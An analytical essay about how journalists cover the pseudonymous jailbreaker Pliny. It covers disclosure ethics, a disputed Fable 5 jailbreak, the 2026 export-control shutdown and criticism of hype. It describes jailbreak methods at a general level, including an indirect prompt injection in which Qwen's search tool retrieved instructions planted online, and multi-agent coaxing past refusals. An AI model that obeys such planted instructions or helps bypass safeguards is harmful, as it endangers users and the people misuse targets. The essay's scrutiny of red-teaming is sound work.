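Pliny also uses the word "disclosure" loosely. When they told VentureBeat that the "disclosure of jailbreak techniques is a public service", they meant posting the techniques for everyone. On TWiT they called themselves a white hat but said "I serve the people first", and admitted that the labs might sometimes see them as a grey hat, a hacker who means well but doesn't always have permission.

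A serious argument for publishing jailbreaks at once is that waiting would leave customers trusting guardrails that the company knows to be weak. Responsible disclosure comes from ordinary software, where a company can usually correct the faulty code. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally gives the company 90 days before it publishes the details. If a jailbreak keeps working for a year after everyone has seen it, as Pliny says many do, the company probably wouldn't have fixed it in 90 days either.

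Private disclosure is also harder for a universal jailbreak, because the finder would have to warn every company whose models it affects. Some of them release open-weight models and can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Publication also lets anyone check the claim and makes it harder for a company to ignore. Pliny says independent researchers need working jailbreaks because companies seldom give them models without guardrails.

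But a long-lasting jailbreak is also the most dangerous kind to publish. If no fix is coming, criminals can use it for a year, while the companies gain little that a private report wouldn't have given them. Pliny says companies train on the published prompts, which suggests that they do respond, even if imperfectly. They could have started before the prompts were public. A company can also update a separate filter much faster than it can retrain a model, so a few weeks' warning may be worth more now than it was in 2024.

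Most of the public benefits don't depend on publishing the prompt immediately. Pliny could announce that a model had failed, show a harmless part of the output, give the method to the company and a few researchers, and set a date for releasing the rest. The deadline would address the worry that companies suppress private reports. This seems clearly better than posting a universal jailbreak on the first day, though it would be wasted effort for a trick that only unlocks rude song lyrics. Pliny's reasons for openness don't really explain why they couldn't wait.

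### The jailbreak Pliny withheld

On July 24, 2026, Pliny announced that they had a universal jailbreak but would not publish it, citing the political climate and the risk of "more model bans".

The word "more" presumably refers to the previous month's US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until then, the main people at risk from a published jailbreak, apart from any victims of its misuse, were Pliny and other jailbreakers. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that it was hard to know what to worry about because there were no clear laws on jailbreaking AI. After the directive, a jailbreak could lead a government to take a model away from its users, which would be a very bad result for Pliny, who wants people to have unrestricted access to AI.

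Pliny said they kept the jailbreak secret because they were worried about how the government would react. They did not say that criminals might use the technique, which is the usual case for responsible disclosure. Responsible disclosure also requires telling the companies, and it is unclear whether Pliny did. If Pliny didn't, the weakness stayed open and anyone else who found it could use it.

No outsider appears to have publicly confirmed that the technique works, and there is no clear sign that Pliny later released it. Pliny's record makes the announcement believable, but "universal" is a strong claim and, as Anthropic found in its contest, not easy to judge. Withholding a jailbreak carries much less risk to Pliny's reputation than publishing it, because thousands of strangers can find out within an hour whether a published one works.

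Pliny could have had the claim checked without publishing anything. An independent tester, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could try the technique on a range of forbidden requests and several companies' models, then report how often it worked and keep the method private. Pliny would need to trust the tester, and the results might still alarm a government. But the test would at least show whether the jailbreak works without having to settle who should have it.

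## How journalists have portrayed Pliny

Reporters could run a small version of such a test whenever Pliny publishes a prompt, but they seldom describe doing so. More often they use a role or comparison that suggests what sort of person Pliny is and how seriously to take Pliny.

### Hobbyist, celebrity or critic

VentureBeat's interviewer, who remembered putting a cannabis leaf on the unlock slider of an iPhone 3G, compared jailbreakers to the "amateur sleuths and hackers" of the early iPhone years. The comparison explains why people jailbreak models for fun and race to be first with each release, but it plays down the risk to other people. A published AI jailbreak could help someone hurt other people, while someone who jailbroke a phone in 2010 mostly endangered their own phone.

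The introduction to the same article asks whether jailbreakers are "simply sowing chaos" for fun, like the Joker, Batman's enemy, or LulzSec, a group that broke into company and government websites in 2011. This is a sharper question than most interviewers have asked, but the interviewer never put it to Pliny. Readers get only Pliny's own view, which is that jailbreakers perform a public service and, where AI companies are concerned, are "helping do their job for them".

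VentureBeat printed no comment from OpenAI or an outside expert. It printed the whole GPT-4o prompt, which let readers check the claim but also let them use the jailbreak. If OpenAI's patch worked, the harm was probably small.

Decrypt, a news site best known for covering cryptocurrency, presents Pliny as a "notorious" celebrity who jailbreaks each new model. The streak is newsworthy because companies like to describe how thoroughly they have tested their models. But Pliny chooses which results to post, and failed attempts would hardly make headlines. The coverage also makes every jailbreak seem equally important, whether it produces rude lyrics or instructions for a weapon. In August 2025, Decrypt relied on Pliny's post and screenshots to report that Pliny had jailbroken OpenAI's new open-weight models on their first day. A screenshot doesn't show how many attempts came before it or whether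 the model's answer is correct.

The podcasts portray Pliny as a critic of safety measures that don't work, and Latent Space calls Pliny's hacker group "white-hat". They take Pliny's arguments seriously, unlike coverage that treats Pliny as a celebrity. But neither podcast interview included anyone from an AI company, so listeners heard that guardrails fail but got no response from the people who build them. "White-hat" also usually implies that the system's owner has agreed to the attack, and there is no sign of that for most of Pliny's published jailbreaks.

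Jamie Bartlett's April 2026 feature in the Guardian instead stressed the toll that the work takes on jailbreakers. Interviewers have hardly asked Pliny about this. The closest Pliny has come to discussing it with them is a story volunteered on TWiT about the voice model that "turned on me". Someone who spends days coaxing a machine into producing the worst material it can may well suffer for it, and coverage that treats jailbreakers as hobbyists or celebrities leaves little room for that. Bartlett's feature is a good corrective, though a jailbreaker's distress doesn't show whether the jailbreaks are important.

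### Asking outside experts

The technology news site The Stack gave a fuller account than most outlets of Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pliny said that an 11-word prompt had made the model produce obscene lyrics by the rapper Cardi B. Months earlier, Pliny had posted text containing jailbreak instructions online. The prompt led the model's search tool to that text, and the model treated it as instructions.

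The article quotes four security specialists. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, in which the harmful instructions are in something the model reads rather than in the user's request. Other observers had called it data poisoning, which would mean that Pliny's text had got into the model's training data. The difference matters because a company can restrict what a search tool retrieves but may have to retrain a poisoned model.

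Simonovich worried less about lyrics than about someone using a similar method to get a coding assistant to install malicious software. Brandyn Murtagh, who finds security flaws for rewards, credited Pliny with turning a mostly theoretical attack into a "tangible, feasible proof of concept". Kevin Breen of Immersive Labs said that such attacks depended on human ingenuity with language and weren't technical at all. He pointed out that developers can clean up their own data but can't fix the whole internet.

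These comments explain what kind of weakness Pliny had apparently found and why it could matter beyond a rude song, but they don't confirm that Pliny found it. The Stack doesn't report that any of the four experts reproduced the jailbreak, and it includes no response from Alibaba. It mentions only that commenters claimed to have done the same thing with other models. It also quotes Pliny calling Qwen 2.5-Max open-source and doesn't correct this, although Alibaba had not released the model's weights.

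### The Fable 5 claim

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model that it considered dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations. When a request to Fable 5 touched on a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology, filters redirected it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

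Pliny soon announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said they had used several AI agents together to obtain useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. They posted screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt.

An Anthropic spokesperson denied to SecurityWeek that Pliny had shown a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. In the company's view, Pliny had only coaxed the model to keep answering after it refused, a well-known weakness of nearly all language models, and had not got past the separate filters that guard against the worst uses. Anthropic examined Pliny's examples and said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained general information already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone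 had got really dangerous material out of the model.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. By the usual definition, coaxing a model past its refusals is a jailbreak, and Anthropic came close to conceding one in its description. The spokesperson used a stricter definition, under which a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Both definitions are reasonable, but readers can't tell from a headline that says "jailbroken" which one is meant.

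Anthropic soon used the word "jailbreak" more broadly. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, defines a jailbreak as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and puts the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then in a "minor" category. It doesn't name Pliny. If Anthropic was counting Pliny's result, it had changed its position, since it had earlier said the result wasn't a jailbreak.

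The statement that some of the outputs came from another model is more damaging, because it is a factual claim. SecurityWeek doesn't specify which outputs these were or what produced them. The cause may have been the automatic switch to Opus 4.8, or Pliny's use of several agents, if some of them ran on other models. Pliny could have made an honest mistake in either case, but if Anthropic is right, some of the screenshots weren't evidence about Fable 5.

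Anthropic was well placed to check because it has usage records that outsiders can't see, but it was also judging its own product, three days or less after launch. SecurityWeek didn't report testing the method, quoted no independent expert, and included no reply from Pliny to the denial. Yet its opening sentence describes the denial as "underscoring the robustness" of Anthropic's filters. Neither the denial nor Pliny's screenshots can establish whether the filters are robust.

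By contrast, the headline of Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) states as fact that someone breached the model within 48 hours and extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes. The Spanish news agency's summary credits "a cybersecurity researcher", presumably Pliny. The word "manuals" suggests that a criminal could follow the material, which Anthropic disputed.

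*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) is a very short post on Schneier on Security, the blog of Bruce Schneier, a leading writer on computer security. It describes the guardrails against cyberattacks, then adds, "Well, that restriction was bypassed within days." It does not mention Anthropic's denial. Readers may take the sentence as an expert's verdict, but the post gives no evidence of a test. One reader, Matthias Urlichs, commented that the result was no surprise given Pliny's record. He doubted that it meant much, because Pliny seemed to have needed every trick they had and most users couldn't do the same.

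### The export controls

Europa Press published its story on the morning of June 12. That evening the US government issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic wrote the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak. Anyone who had read about Pliny that morning could easily have assumed Pliny was the cause.

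Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) instead traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown that shut down Anthropic's most* (2026) relayed a similar account from the Wall Street Journal, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding.

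*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article based on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved, gives the fullest reconstruction. On Thursday, June 11, Jassy brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did that day. On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and then imposed the controls. None of these accounts mentions Pliny.

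*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak came from a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government. This makes Pliny an even less likely source. The description fits Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but it would be a strange way to describe an anonymous hacker whose claim Anthropic had publicly rejected.

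Pliny's techniques also differed from the one the government described to Anthropic. Pliny described using several agents to get answers on subjects from chemistry to manipulation. Anthropic wrote in its June 12 statement that the government had given it verbal evidence of a single potential jailbreak, which was essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later confirmed that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon report, in which Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

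Amazon's finding was one of several pressures on the government. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over which foreign organisations it had allowed to use Mythos. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected that a group linked to China had used Amazon's jailbreak, though Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had.

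There is no good evidence that Pliny's claim played any part, and there is quite a lot of evidence for other causes. The claim could still have played a part, because an official may have seen Pliny's post and nobody has published everything the other five companies said, but the order of events doesn't make this more likely. Pliny's comment in July about the risk of "more model bans" is not an admission, since anyone who had followed the news could have said it.

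The jailbreak that did lead to the shutdown was fairly undramatic. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist Anthropic had shown the report to, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

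### The charge of hype

Some people in the field think the press has made too much of Pliny from the beginning. Daily News' *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits* summarises one such criticism, from someone who claims to work on guardrails at a very large cloud company. The critic called the exploits "slop" and said Pliny relies on old, basic methods, such as padding a prompt with extra text or swapping characters, which safety teams deal with easily. According to the critic, the results are often invented code or information that anyone could find with a search engine.

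The complaint about basic methods is the weakest part of this criticism. If a simple trick works on a model that a company has spent months protecting, its simplicity makes the company look worse and means more people could use it. Breen made much the same point about Qwen when he said that none of these attacks was technical and that people kept finding new ones. Anthropic also described coaxing a model past its refusals as a longstanding limitation of nearly every model, which it would be unlikely to do if safety teams could easily stop these attacks. The critic may have been thinking of separate filters instead.

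The complaint about worthless results is much more serious. A model that has stopped refusing may still get the chemistry wrong or write code that doesn't run, and a screenshot of a confident answer looks the same either way. Anthropic's response on Fable 5 supports the critic, at least on public information. Checking the results would take a specialist, and for the most dangerous subjects an outlet couldn't responsibly publish enough detail for readers to judge.

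There appears to be no public record of Pliny replying directly to the Reddit post. Pliny has said in interviews that old techniques keep working, which partly answers the first complaint. Pliny also tests jailbreaks with drug recipes, which they can check. That partly answers the second complaint, but it doesn't carry over to malicious software or explosives. Like Pliny, the critic is anonymous, so readers can't check either one's credentials. Someone who builds guardrails also has an obvious reason to belittle a person who breaks them.

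The critic also argued that sensational jailbreaks frighten the public and lead to restrictive policies that would hurt people who build and run open models. The events of June 2026 do not clearly support this argument. Pliny's loud public claim had no visible effect on policy, while everyone lost access to a model because of a modest finding that Amazon had reported to Anthropic and the government.

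After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks that would help reporters ask better questions. It is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The system rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can get it. By Anthropic's account, Pliny's Fable 5 result would score very low on the first measure. Pliny says the result covered many subjects. But a method that needs several agents and an expert to run them is harder to use than a single prompt. The companies drafting the system have an interest in low scores, so someone else should probably do the scoring.

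### Reporting on someone without a name

Because Pliny is anonymous, reporters can't point to a degree, an employer or a published career, so they give readers other reasons to listen. The Stack calls Pliny a "self-styled agent whisperer and AI researcher" and mentions an "almost cult following". SecurityWeek uses both "AI hacker" and "AI researcher". These labels imply different amounts of training, and none of the reporters explains their choice.

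The TIME listing is an impressive credential, but it is poor evidence that Pliny's claims are reliable. TIME's printed entry describes Pliny's reputation and audience but cites no test of Pliny's work. Press coverage presumably helped build that audience, so a reporter who uses the listing as evidence is partly citing earlier reporters. SecurityWeek's Fable 5 story didn't mention the listing and was no worse without it.

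Pliny's interests are harder to check than their skill. Anyone can try a published prompt, but readers can't find out who pays Pliny, whether a client competes with the company whose model Pliny has just attacked, or whether a private contract keeps some results secret. Herrera and Nolan also relied on unnamed people, but they described them as familiar with Amazon or with Anthropic, which gives readers some idea of a source's possible bias. Reporters could ask Pliny for similar information, such as whether any AI company or investor had paid them in the past year, and print the answer or the refusal.

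There are still decent reasons to let Pliny stay anonymous. Companies can ban them, the law on jailbreaking was unclear when Pliny spoke to VentureBeat, and governments now treat some jailbreaks as a national security matter. A person who embarrasses rich companies and publishes things that criminals might want could also attract dangerous attention. Knowing Pliny's legal name would also add very little to the evidence that a particular jailbreak works.

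An editor can also learn a source's name in confidence, check their work and finances, and print only the pseudonym. VentureBeat told readers it had agreed to use a pseudonym but didn't say whether it knew who Pliny was. An outlet that has made such checks should say so, because readers could then give more weight to what Pliny says about their own contracts and clients.
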